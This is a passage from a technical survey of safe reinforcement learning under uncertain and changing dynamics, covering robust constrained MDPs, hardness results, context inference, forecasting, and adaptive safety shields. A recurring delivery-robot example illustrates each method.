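and the worst dynamics for reward, $P$, may differ from the worst dynamics for cost, $P'$. For example, suppose the robot might work on bare floors or on rubber matting, which prevents crashes but makes more trips late and so less rewarding. The Lagrangian then takes the robot's reward from the matting and its crashes from the bare floor. No single set of transition probabilities gives that score, so the training step is no longer an ordinary MDP.

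The proof that CMDPs have zero duality gap also fails for robust CMDPs. It relies on a policy whose occupancy measure is the average of two other policies' measures. In a robust CMDP, a policy has a different occupancy measure under each set of dynamics, and a policy that matches the average under one set may not match it under another.

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-state example in which the duality gap is positive. The agent earns 1 for each step in the first state but must spend some time in the second. From the first state it can stay or try to move, and an attempt to move fails with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. From the second state it always returns. Reward is lowest when attempts usually succeed, while time in the second state is lowest when they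 usually fail.

If the agent tries to move with probability $x$ and the discount factor is 0.5, the two worst cases are

$$\text{reward} = \frac{1}{0.5 + 0.1875x}, \qquad \text{time in the second state} = \frac{0.125x}{0.5 + 0.0625x}.$$

With a required time of 0.1, the agent must try at least 42% of the time, which earns 1.727. The dual problem gives 1.755, so the gap is about 0.03. A gap removes the usual reason for expecting a primal-dual algorithm to succeed, though Ma and colleagues point out that it doesn't prove that every such algorithm will fail.

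### When strong duality still holds

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, close the duality gap by allowing mixtures of policies. The agent draws one policy from the mixture at the start of each episode and follows it until the end. They define the mixture's worst-case reward and cost as the averages of its members' worst cases. Both are then linear in the mixing probabilities, and the gap is zero if some mixture satisfies every constraint with a margin.

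In the two-state example, the agent can draw "always try" with probability 0.45 and "never try" otherwise. This spends exactly 0.1 in the second state and earns 1.755, the same as the dual value. However, in 55% of episodes the agent never visits the second state, the same weakness as in the fleet of 900 robots that each drew a policy once.

Even with no duality gap, an algorithm still has to find the best policy for each multiplier. For ordinary constrained problems and for robust problems without constraints, it can do this by repeatedly picking the action that looks best in each state. Zhang and colleagues prove that this approach fails in general for robust problems with constraints. They make it work for one kind of range of dynamics, called $R$-contamination, in which each transition follows the estimated dynamics except for a fixed probability that it could lead to any state. The agent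 can handle this by planning over a shorter horizon.

Gradient methods also have trouble here. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with only two sets of dynamics. A change that improves the objective under one set raises the constrained cost under the other, so the two gradients cancel at a poor policy and training stops there.

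### The epigraph method

Kitamura and colleagues propose avoiding the sum of gradients altogether. Their method turns the objective into another constraint, by setting a target for it and asking whether any policy can meet the target and the limits together. Stated for rewards, it works like this:

1. Choose a target reward $R$ halfway between the lowest and highest values still possible.
2. Find the policy that minimises the larger of two quantities: the shortfall of its worst-case reward from $R$, and the excess of its worst-case cost over the limit. Each gradient step reduces whichever is larger at the time.
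3. If the result is zero or less, the target is achievable, so raise it. Otherwise lower it.

For the robot on dry or wet floors, the quantity in step 2 is $\max\big(R - 4 - 6f,\; 0.45f - 0.05\big)$, where the second term is the wet-floor crash rate minus the limit. In a search between 4 and 10, the targets 7, 5.5 and 4.75 are too high, and 4.375 is achievable. With further halving, the targets converge to 4.67.

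The 2024 paper claimed the first guarantee of a near-optimal policy for robust CMDPs, using on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ evaluations of worst-case reward and cost. An erratum on its first page withdraws that guarantee because the proof that step 2 can't get stuck contains an error. The search over targets is still valid, but it depends on solving step 2 correctly.

The experiments are still useful evidence for small problems. Kitamura and colleagues compared the epigraph method with Lagrangian training in randomly generated environments with five constraints, using ten random seeds. They tested a range of five separate environments, a rectangular range around one environment, and an ordinary CMDP. The epigraph method quickly found a policy that met the limits at a low objective cost in all three. The Lagrangian method failed to meet the limits in the rectangular case, and averaging its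 policies failed with the five environments.

### How hard the problem is

Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, show that the guarantee is false, so no better proof could establish it. They give an example without constraints that has three states, two actions and two sets of dynamics. Always taking one action has a worst-case cost of 0.1, and always taking the other has 0.505. Gradient descent with small steps, started at the worse policy, never gets away from it. The two sets of dynamics require opposite changes to the policy, so following one gradient at a time doesn't help.

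They also prove that finding a near-optimal policy for a robust CMDP is NP-hard, even with an $(s,a)$-rectangular range. Deciding whether any policy meets the limits is also NP-hard. The hardness comes from having several constraints. With only one constraint, checking feasibility means minimising a single worst-case cost, which dynamic programming can do efficiently for a rectangular range.

The 2026 paper identifies two conditions, either of which is enough for gradient descent to work. The first is that every policy has a single worst set of dynamics. The second is that each policy has one worst case that gives the highest future cost for every action in every state, so a change that improves the policy under that case also improves it under its other worst cases. A designer can meet the first condition by subtracting a penalty for departing from the estimated dynamics when computing the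 worst case, but this changes the problem and gives extreme dynamics less weight.

This caveat applies to the guarantees of two methods from 2025. In *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) avoid the search over targets. If any limit is exceeded, their algorithm reduces the worst excess; otherwise, it reduces the objective cost. They prove that after on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates, it finds a near-optimal policy within the limits.

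The proof assumes that the best policy stays below every limit by a known margin. The robot example doesn't meet this assumption because its best policy is exactly at the limit, as one would expect whenever a limit affects which policy is best. Without the margin, the method needs about $1/\varepsilon^4$ updates and may exceed the limits by $\varepsilon$. Both results also assume that one policy is best for the combined objective from every starting state, which is a strong assumption for a constrained problem. Unless P = NP, assumptions like these must exclude the computationally hard cases.

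On a task where a swimmer crosses six islands in increasingly dangerous water, the method took 49 seconds, compared with 191 to 290 seconds for the epigraph method. It was also the only method tested that met the limit.

Ma and colleagues also work without a multiplier. Their algorithm improves the constraint when the policy violates it, improves the reward when that has fallen behind, and keeps the best acceptable policy it has found. The error shrinks during training, but only to a level proportional to the width of the range of dynamics. This is reassuring for small modelling errors, but much less so for a floor where the crash probability may be 0.2 or 0.5. In a test on a small grid, the algorithm learned a longer route that was safe even when the ground was slippery, while a non-robust version learned the shortest route, which was unsafe on slippery ground.

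*Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) extends this kind of method to long-run averages. It also notes that searches over a target can fail when the estimates of worst-case values are noisy, as they usually are when an agent learns from experience.

### Planning against bounded drift

An agent that plans for a fixed range of dynamics has to assume on every trip that the floor might already be wet. If conditions change slowly and the agent can measure them, it can be less cautious. *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier and Rachelson, 2019) assumes that the agent has an accurate snapshot of the current dynamics and knows the fastest rate at which they can change. If that rate is $L$ per step, the dynamics $n$ steps ahead lie within a distance $nL$ of the snapshot,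 so the range widens as the agent plans further ahead.

The algorithm searches a tree of possible futures, as a chess program does. It chooses the action with the highest value at the agent's turns and assumes the worst dynamics within the range at the environment's turns. The agent takes the first action, gets a new snapshot and plans again. To keep the search manageable, the algorithm limits each future set of dynamics only by its distance from the snapshot, so it may consider sudden jumps between consecutive steps that the real environment could not make.

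The method has no cost limit, but the widening range is easy to apply to the robot. Suppose the floor takes at least 300 trips to go from dry to wet, and the crash probability of a fast trip rises by at most 0.001 per trip and that of a slow trip by at most 0.0001. If the robot gets a new measurement every 100 trips, it can go fast on 44% of trips just after a measurement, falling to 26% just before the next. On a floor that stays dry, its average reward is 6.04 per trip, so the reward lost to caution falls from 30% to 9%.

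However, the robot has no moisture sensor, and estimating crash probabilities from its own crashes would take hundreds of trips, during which the floor could change. Tomashevskiy instead criticizes the method for reacting to changes without predicting them. The agent prepares for the worst drift in every direction, even if past changes show a clear trend.

### When the true dynamics leave the range

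The guarantee covers only dynamics within the range. If the range includes the dry and wet floors but not an oily one, and someone spills oil, the robot still goes fast on 1 trip in 9 and crashes on 16% of its trips. A robot that kept its dual update running would slow down as its crashes accumulated, but a fixed robust policy doesn't respond to crashes, so the crash rate stays above the limit until the oil is gone.

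A bound on drift can fail even when the new conditions are familiar. If a bucket tips over just after a measurement, the floor goes from dry to wet in one trip instead of 300. The robot then goes fast on 44% of its trips and crashes on 25% of them. Planning for the fixed range of dry and wet floors would have kept it within its limit.

Small departures from the range do less damage. If the crash probabilities are 10% higher than the wet-floor values, the robust policy's crash rate rises from 0.1 to 0.11. The same departure can do more damage in a long task, as Chandak and colleagues' bound showed. In either case, the robot can tell that the floor has left the range only from its own record of crashes.

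## Detecting and forecasting changed conditions

A policy that is safe on every floor in its range gives up reward whenever the floor is dry. If the delivery robot could tell from its own trips whether the floor was wet, it could use the right policy for each floor without a moisture sensor. Whether the floor is wet is a hidden context, a variable that determines the dynamics but the agent doesn't observe. Inferring it is a way to get the larger state described earlier without a sensor.

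### Why an average over conditions is not enough

Suppose 10% of trips are wet and the robot can't tell which. Averaged over both floors, a fast trip crashes with probability $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.23$ and a slow one with probability 0.023. The limit of 0.1 allows the robot to go fast on 37% of its trips. An algorithm that trains on a mix of both floors and constrains the average cost looks for this policy.

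| Policy | Crashes per dry trip | Crashes per wet trip | Crashes per trip overall | Reward per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37% fast on every floor | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 6.23 |
| Best policy for each floor | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 6.47 |
| Wet-floor policy everywhere | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 4.67 |

The 37% policy meets the limit on average but crashes on more than one wet trip in five. Rare conditions get the least protection because they barely affect the average. If only 1% of trips were wet, the crash rate on those trips would be almost 25%. Knowing whether the floor is wet would improve both safety on wet trips and total reward.

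### Inferring a hidden mode

The simplest model of a hidden context is the hidden-mode MDP, which Tomashevskiy's survey traces to a 2001 paper by Choi and colleagues. It treats the environment as a fixed number of ordinary MDPs, called modes, with fixed probabilities of switching between them. The designer has to know the number of modes, but the agent can learn the rest from past data with the Baum-Welch algorithm, which alternates between estimating which mode probably held at each step and using those estimates to update the modes. A later method by Da Silva and colleagues detects modes that the designer did not list in advance.

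Once the agent knows the modes, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each one. Let $b$ be the robot's probability that the floor is wet. After it makes a trip at speed $a$ with outcome $o$, the new probability is

$$b' = \frac{b\, P_{\text{wet}}(o \mid a)}{b\, P_{\text{wet}}(o \mid a) + (1-b)\, P_{\text{dry}}(o \mid a)}.$$

Before the next trip, the robot also adjusts $b'$ for the chance that the floor has changed.

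A crash multiplies the odds of a wet floor by 2.5 at either speed. One crash raises a 10% probability to 22%, and three in a row raise it to 63%. A safe arrival multiplies the odds by 0.63 after a fast trip but by 0.97 after a slow one, so slow trips provide little evidence about the floor. If the floor has become wet, the robot needs about 20 fast trips or about 270 slow ones to go from 10% to 90% certainty.

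Caution therefore delays detection. A robot that keeps to its dry-floor policy takes about 41 trips to reach a 90% probability that the floor is wet, and it crashes about 6 more times than its limit allows. When the floor dries again, a robot on the wet-floor policy takes about 136 trips to bring that probability down to 10%. This delay reduces the robot's reward instead of causing extra crashes.

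### False alarms, missed changes and delay

The robot could instead count its crashes over a block of trips and switch to the wet-floor policy if there are too many. Assume it goes fast on 4 trips in 9 until it switches, so its crash rate is 0.1 on a dry floor and 0.25 on a wet one.

| Trips per block | Crashes that trigger the alarm | False alarms, per dry block | Missed changes, per wet block | Extra crashes in one wet block |
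|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 13% | 23% | 3 |
| 50 | 9 | 6% | 9% | 7.5 |
| 50 | 12 | 0.3% | 38% | 7.5 |
| 200 | 34 | Under 1% | Under 1% | 30 |

Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more changes. Longer blocks reduce both errors, but the robot crashes more times before it reacts. The table also makes the alarm look more reliable than it is if wet floors are rare. When one block in ten is wet, a 50-trip block with a threshold of 9 produces 5.2 false alarms for every 9.1 correct ones, so more than a third of its alarms are false.

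In theory, detection can match a well-chosen restart schedule. *Non-stationary Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Jin and Lavaei, 2022) gives algorithms that detect changes in the value estimates without knowing the variation budget $B$. Over $K$ episodes, their dynamic regret is of order $K^{2/3}B^{1/3}$, the same dependence on $K$ and $B$ as for restarts timed with a known budget, though the bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with episode length. But the problem has no cost limit. Risk enters through the objective, which penalises or rewards variability in the return, so the result doesn't show how many violations a constrained agent would commit before detecting a change.

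### Planning with an inferred context

A list of modes is of little use when conditions vary continuously, as when a robot arm has to feed patients who all move differently. In *Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) instead use a latent-variable model, which summarises recent transitions as a short list of numbers. A prior model, trained in a simulator without disturbances, predicts the next state, and a disturbance model adds a correction based on the transitions seen so far in the episode.

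At each step, the agent plans as follows:

1. It samples many sequences of actions and uses the combined model to simulate several possible outcomes of each.
2. It subtracts a large fixed penalty for every step at which the probability of an unsafe state exceeds $\delta$.
3. It repeats the safety check using the prior model alone, and subtracts the same penalty for each failure.
4. It scores each sequence by the average of its worst outcomes, takes the first action of the best one, and plans again after seeing the result.

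The disturbance model is unreliable early on, so a plan must pass a check with the prior model as well as with the combined model. For the delivery robot, a prior model of a dry floor would guard against an overly optimistic estimate after a lucky run of fast trips, but it would not help detect a wet floor.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a task of swinging a pole upright, with a new pole length and new masses in each episode, and on a simulated feeding robot that had to avoid touching the patient. Over ten seeds, the method had higher returns and fewer violations than one that retrains its network on the latest transitions. A planner with no context did better early in training in most environments, but then stopped improving. Removing the prior-model check raised the violation rate and barely changed the return.

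The method assumes that the designer knows which states are safe and that conditions change only between episodes. It also needs informative transitions. The feeding simulation produces ten transitions a second, each describing the patient's movement, whereas the delivery robot learns only whether it crashed. If each shift of ten trips were an episode, the robot's estimated probability that the floor is wet would typically rise from 10% to only about 25% by the end of a wet shift. A sensor that measured wheel slip would help far more than a better inference algorithm.

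### Learning a starting point for new tasks

An agent can also prepare for change without identifying the context, by starting each new task from a policy that adapts quickly. This is the idea of meta-learning. In *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024) apply it to a sequence of CMDPs with a method they call Meta-SRL.

Within each task, the agent runs an algorithm that improves the reward when the policy meets every limit and otherwise reduces one of the violated costs. If it starts from policy $\pi_0$ and makes $M$ updates with learning rate $\alpha$, both the reward gap and the violation of the resulting policy are at most

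$$\frac{2}{\alpha M}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star, \pi_0) + \alpha\, G, \qquad G = \frac{4\, c_{\max}^2\, |S|\,|A|}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}$ measures how far the starting policy is from the task's best policy $\pi^\star$, and $c_{\max}$ is the largest reward or cost per step. The best learning rate makes the bound proportional to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/M}$. After each task, Meta-SRL adjusts $\pi_0$ and $\alpha$ to lower this bound for the tasks seen so far.

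Suppose half of the delivery robot's tasks are dry and half are wet. The best policy goes fast on 4 trips in 9 when it is dry and 1 trip in 9 when it is wet, so the best shared starting policy goes fast on 28% of trips, the average of the two. Its average $\mathrm{KL}$ distance from the two best policies is 0.073, compared with 0.175 for a policy that goes fast half the time. With $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards scaled to at most 1 and a discounted limit of 1, the bound falls to the size of the limit after about 4,700 updates from the shared policy and 11,200 from the 50% policy.

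Khattar and colleagues prove that the average gap and violation over $T$ tasks are of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat D^2 + T^{-1/2} + \mathcal{E}_T / T}{M}}.$$

The term $T^{-1/2}$ shrinks as the agent sees more tasks. The term $\mathcal{E}_T$ is the total estimation error, which arises because the agent never learns the true best policies. The term $\hat D^2$ is the average distance between the policies it found and the best shared starting point. More experience can't remove $\hat D^2$, so dissimilar tasks limit how much meta-learning can help.

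On dissimilar versions of a grid-world task and a swinging-arm task, Meta-SRL reached high reward and low constraint violation faster than agents that started from a random policy, another task's policy or an average of earlier policies. Simple averaging did badly even when the tasks were similar. Meta-SRL gives more weight to states that the learned policies visit often, which Khattar and colleagues think helps when a hole in the grid world's ice moves and the safe route changes.

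These results don't make the start of a new task safe. With a starting share of 28% fast, the robot crashes on 17.5% of its trips on a wet floor. If wet tasks make up only a tenth of the total, the best starting share rises to 41% and the wet-floor crash rate to 23.5%. The starting policy therefore has the same weakness as any average over conditions. The bound covers only the agent's policy after $M$ updates, and only on average over tasks. Khattar and colleagues leave zero violation and non-stationary environments to future work.

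### Forecasting a policy's performance

An agent that infers the current context still reacts only after conditions have changed. If the changes follow a trend, the agent can forecast instead. *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) treats a policy's past performance as a time series and extrapolates it, without modelling the environment. SPIN, a 2020 algorithm by Chandak and colleagues, adds a safety test to this approach.

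SPIN estimates how a new policy would have performed in past episodes where the agent followed a different one. It weights the old results by how much more or less likely the new policy was to take the same actions. If the delivery robot went slow with probability 5/9, SPIN would evaluate an always-slow policy by counting each slow trip 1.8 times and ignoring the fast ones. SPIN then fits a curve through these estimates and extends it to a future episode.

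Suppose a policy's crash rate rises by 0.005 a week, from 0.05 in week 1 to 0.095 in week 10. The average over those ten weeks is 0.0725, which is below a limit of 0.1, but if the rise continues, the rate will reach the limit in week 11 and exceed it in week 12.

To allow for error, SPIN flips the signs of the errors around the curve at random, refits it many times, and uses the spread of the results as a margin. It replaces the current safe policy only if the lower end of the new policy's forecast is above the upper end of the safe policy's. Separate data for choosing the new policy and testing it prevent a lucky fit from passing. The aim is

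$$\Pr\big( \rho(\pi_{\text{new}}, k+\delta) \ge \rho(\pi_{\text{safe}}, k+\delta) \big) \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where $\rho(\pi, k+\delta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in an episode $\delta$ episodes ahead.

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system whose users' interests change with the seasons. The table shows how often each method deployed a policy worse than the safe one, against a target of 5%.

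| Method | No change | Slow change | Medium change | Fast change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Safety test that assumes no change | 0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Forecasts without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

The test that ignored change failed most often when change was slow. Fast change made its estimates so noisy that they rarely met the confidence level required to replace the safe policy, while data from a slowly changing environment looked like data from a stable one. This is worrying for designers who expect a fixed-environment method to cope with gradual drift.

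In SPIN, "safe" means no worse than an existing policy, a much weaker requirement than a cost limit. If the baseline goes fast on 4 trips in 9 and the floor becomes wet, SPIN could keep that policy indefinitely, with a crash rate of 0.25. The forecasting step would work equally well on costs, so a designer could compare the upper end of a cost forecast with the limit, though the forecast would still miss sudden changes.

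### Tightening a shield before a change

Even with a good forecast, the policy needs time to adapt. A shield can act sooner, because it can block a dangerous action whatever the policy has learned. It usually applies a threshold to each action, which is stricter than a limit on expected cost. With any threshold between 0.02 and 0.2, the delivery robot on a dry floor would always go slow, and with a higher one it could always go fast, so no fixed threshold produces the 4-in-9 mixture.

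Tomashevskiy's July 2026 paper on adjustment speed varies the threshold according to whether the agent is likely to cope with a coming change. A network summarises recent transitions as a context $\hat\kappa_t$, and another forecasts the context $\Delta = 10$ updates ahead. The method compares the size of the forecast shift with shifts after which the agent recovered:

$$
\begin{aligned}
A_t &= \big\| \hat\kappa_{t+\Delta} - \hat\kappa_t \big\|, \\
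C_{\text{adapt}} &= \text{Quantile}_q\big\{ A_t : \text{average violation over the next } H_{\text{rec}} \text{ steps} \le \eta \big\}, \\
\rho_t &= \frac{A_t}{C_{\text{adapt}} + \epsilon}, \\
\tau_t &= \tau_0 - \lambda \max(0,\, \rho_t - 1).
\end{aligned}
$$

$C_{\text{adapt}}$ is a chosen quantile of the shifts after which the violation rate stayed at or below $\eta$ over a recovery period of $H_{\text{rec}}$ steps. In the last line, $\lambda$ is a fixed coefficient, not a Lagrange multiplier. When the forecast shift exceeds $C_{\text{adapt}}$, the threshold $\tau_t$ falls below its usual value $\tau_0$. The shield then blocks any action whose predicted cost is above $\tau_t$ and substitutes the least risky permitted action, or a cautious fallback if no action is permitted.

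For the robot, let the context be the crash probability of a fast trip. Suppose the robot has recovered from shifts of up to 0.1, and the crash probability is forecast to rise from 0.2 to 0.35. Ignoring $\epsilon$, $\rho_t$ is 1.5, and with $\tau_0 = 0.25$ and $\lambda = 0.2$ the threshold falls to 0.15. The shield then blocks fast trips while the floor is still dry. But $A_t$ measures the size of a shift and not its direction, so a forecast drop from 0.5 to 0.35 would tighten the shield just as much. The calibration also leaves out shifts from which the agent failed to recover. If it recovered from half of the shifts of a given size, those successes still count as evidence that it can handle shifts of that size.

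Tomashevskiy tested the method on a simulated car merging onto a highway, where traffic density, speed, aggressiveness and sensor noise varied. One version used the shield, another subtracted a penalty from the reward when $\rho_t$ exceeded 1, and a third did both. The table gives the share of unsafe steps, with 95% confidence intervals over ten seeds.

| Method | First 1,000 steps after a switch | Worst 1,000-step stretch | Steps 3,000 to 5,000 after a switch |
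|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.084 ± 0.004 | 0.070 ± 0.005 |
| Penalty only | 0.056 ± 0.022 | 0.042 ± 0.027 | 0.060 ± 0.005 |
| Shield only | 0.051 ± 0.012 | 0.034 ± 0.017 | 0.031 ± 0.006 |
| Both | 0.044 ± 0.010 | 0.054 ± 0.010 | 0.040 ± 0.003 |

The shield reduced violations, but the experiment provides little evidence about recovery from a change. Conditions switched about every other step, so each 1,000-step window contained about 500 further switches. The agent without the shield was no less safe just after a switch than thousands of steps later. The experiment also did not include a shield with a fixed threshold for comparison, so the benefit may come from shielding rather than from forecasting. Tomashevskiy does not fully report task reward, so it is unclear how much the shield's caution reduced it.

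### Constraints that follow the forecast

Two related papers do include a fixed constraint for comparison. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, published in May, combines three constraints and permits an action only if it satisfies all of them:

- **Context-based:** the required gap to other cars, the time to collision and similar thresholds change with the current and forecast traffic.
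- **Adaptation speed:** the thresholds tighten when the forecast change is faster than changes the agent has recently handled, much as in the July paper.
- **Budget-based:** the predicted cost of each action must not exceed a share of the remaining safety budget.

If $B_t$ is the remaining budget and $N_t$ the number of steps left, that share is

$$\tau_t = \frac{B_t}{(N_t + \epsilon)\,\big(1 + \beta \max(0,\, \rho_t - 1) + \alpha R_t\big)},$$

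where $R_t$ is the predicted risk and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed weights. For a robot with a budget of one crash in ten trips and no extra predicted risk, the threshold starts at 0.1, so it must go slow. After five trips without a crash, the threshold reaches 0.2 and the robot can go fast. If it crashes, the budget is zero and even a slow trip is forbidden, so the robot needs a fallback such as staying at the depot.

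On the merging task, over 30 runs from ten seeds, the results were:

| Method | Unsafe steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 ± 15.05 | 177.56 ± 8.87 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 ± 0.09 | 119.48 ± 2.74 |
| Adaptive constraints | 1.55 ± 0.01 | 109.70 ± 1.21 |

The fixed constraints removed 97% of the violations. Adapting them removed two thirds of the remaining violations and reduced the reward by another 8%. But the detector read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, so the test did not show whether an agent can infer them.

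The method in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, September 2026) infers the context from transitions at the start of each episode and forecasts later contexts. It uses conformal calibration to put a range around each forecast, wide enough to cover a chosen share of recent forecast errors. For example, if 95% of the robot's recent forecasts of the probability of crashing on a fast trip were off by at most 0.1, a forecast of 0.2 would make it plan for 0.3.

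A filter then accepts only actions that keep a safe distance from other cars throughout this range. With conditions changing between 30% of episodes, the collision rates, averaged over two learning algorithms with three seeds each, were:

| Method | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 17.52% |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% |
| Constraint based on the inferred context | 2.74% |
| Forecast without calibration | 2.03% |
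| Forecast with calibration | 0.21% |

Inferring the context helped a great deal, forecasting added little by itself, and calibrating the forecasts cut the remaining collisions by about 90%. Some of that gain may come from ordinary caution. The method assumes that the context is constant within an episode, but the filter applies forecasts for later episodes to later steps of the current one, so it allows for a wider range of conditions than the assumption requires.

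Reductions on three other road layouts were also large, between 92% and 97%. However, the figures given for the highway layout, 11.76% without the filter and 0.34% with it, exactly match the averages of the paper's detailed results for merging. The two labels may be swapped in the table, in which case the reduction on the highway was 87%.

The paper proves that the car keeps its distance for the next $n$ steps with probability at least $1 - \alpha - nq$, where $\alpha$ is the chance that the true context lies outside the range and $q$ is the chance that a distance prediction is too optimistic at any one step. With $\alpha = 0.05$, $q = 0.01$ and $n = 10$, this lower bound is 85%. Over 100 steps, the upper bound on the probability of a violation is 1.05, so it guarantees nothing. The proof also requires forecast errors to follow the same distribution as in the past, which would not hold under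 a new kind of change.

### When the shield is out of date

A shield can block dangerous actions before the policy relearns, but its estimate of danger can be just as outdated. Suppose the robot's shield uses estimates from a dry floor and blocks any trip with a predicted crash probability above 0.25. When the floor gets wet, the shield still predicts 0.2 for a fast trip and allows all of them, although half now crash. If the policy and the shield learn from the same data, they will be wrong at the same time.

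Updating the shield online shortens the delay in responding to a change but doesn't eliminate it. Tomashevskiy's survey describes a shield by Carr and colleagues that uses past actions and observations to track which hidden states are possible. The survey notes that such updates are reactive, so the shield can lag behind the environment. Until the evidence is clear, a designer can fall back on a robust policy, though it usually earns less reward.

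An accurate shield may still leave no good action available. On ice, even a slow trip has a 0.15 probability of ending in a crash, so a threshold of 0.1 rules out both speeds. The delivery robot can wait at the depot, but a car halfway through a merge may have no equally safe fallback.

Blocking actions also slows the discovery that conditions have improved. If the shield stops all fast trips on a wet floor and the floor then dries, the robot needs about 360 slow trips to lower its estimated probability that the floor is wet from 90% to 10%. Allowing one fast trip in nine, as the wet-floor policy does, cuts this to 136 trips.
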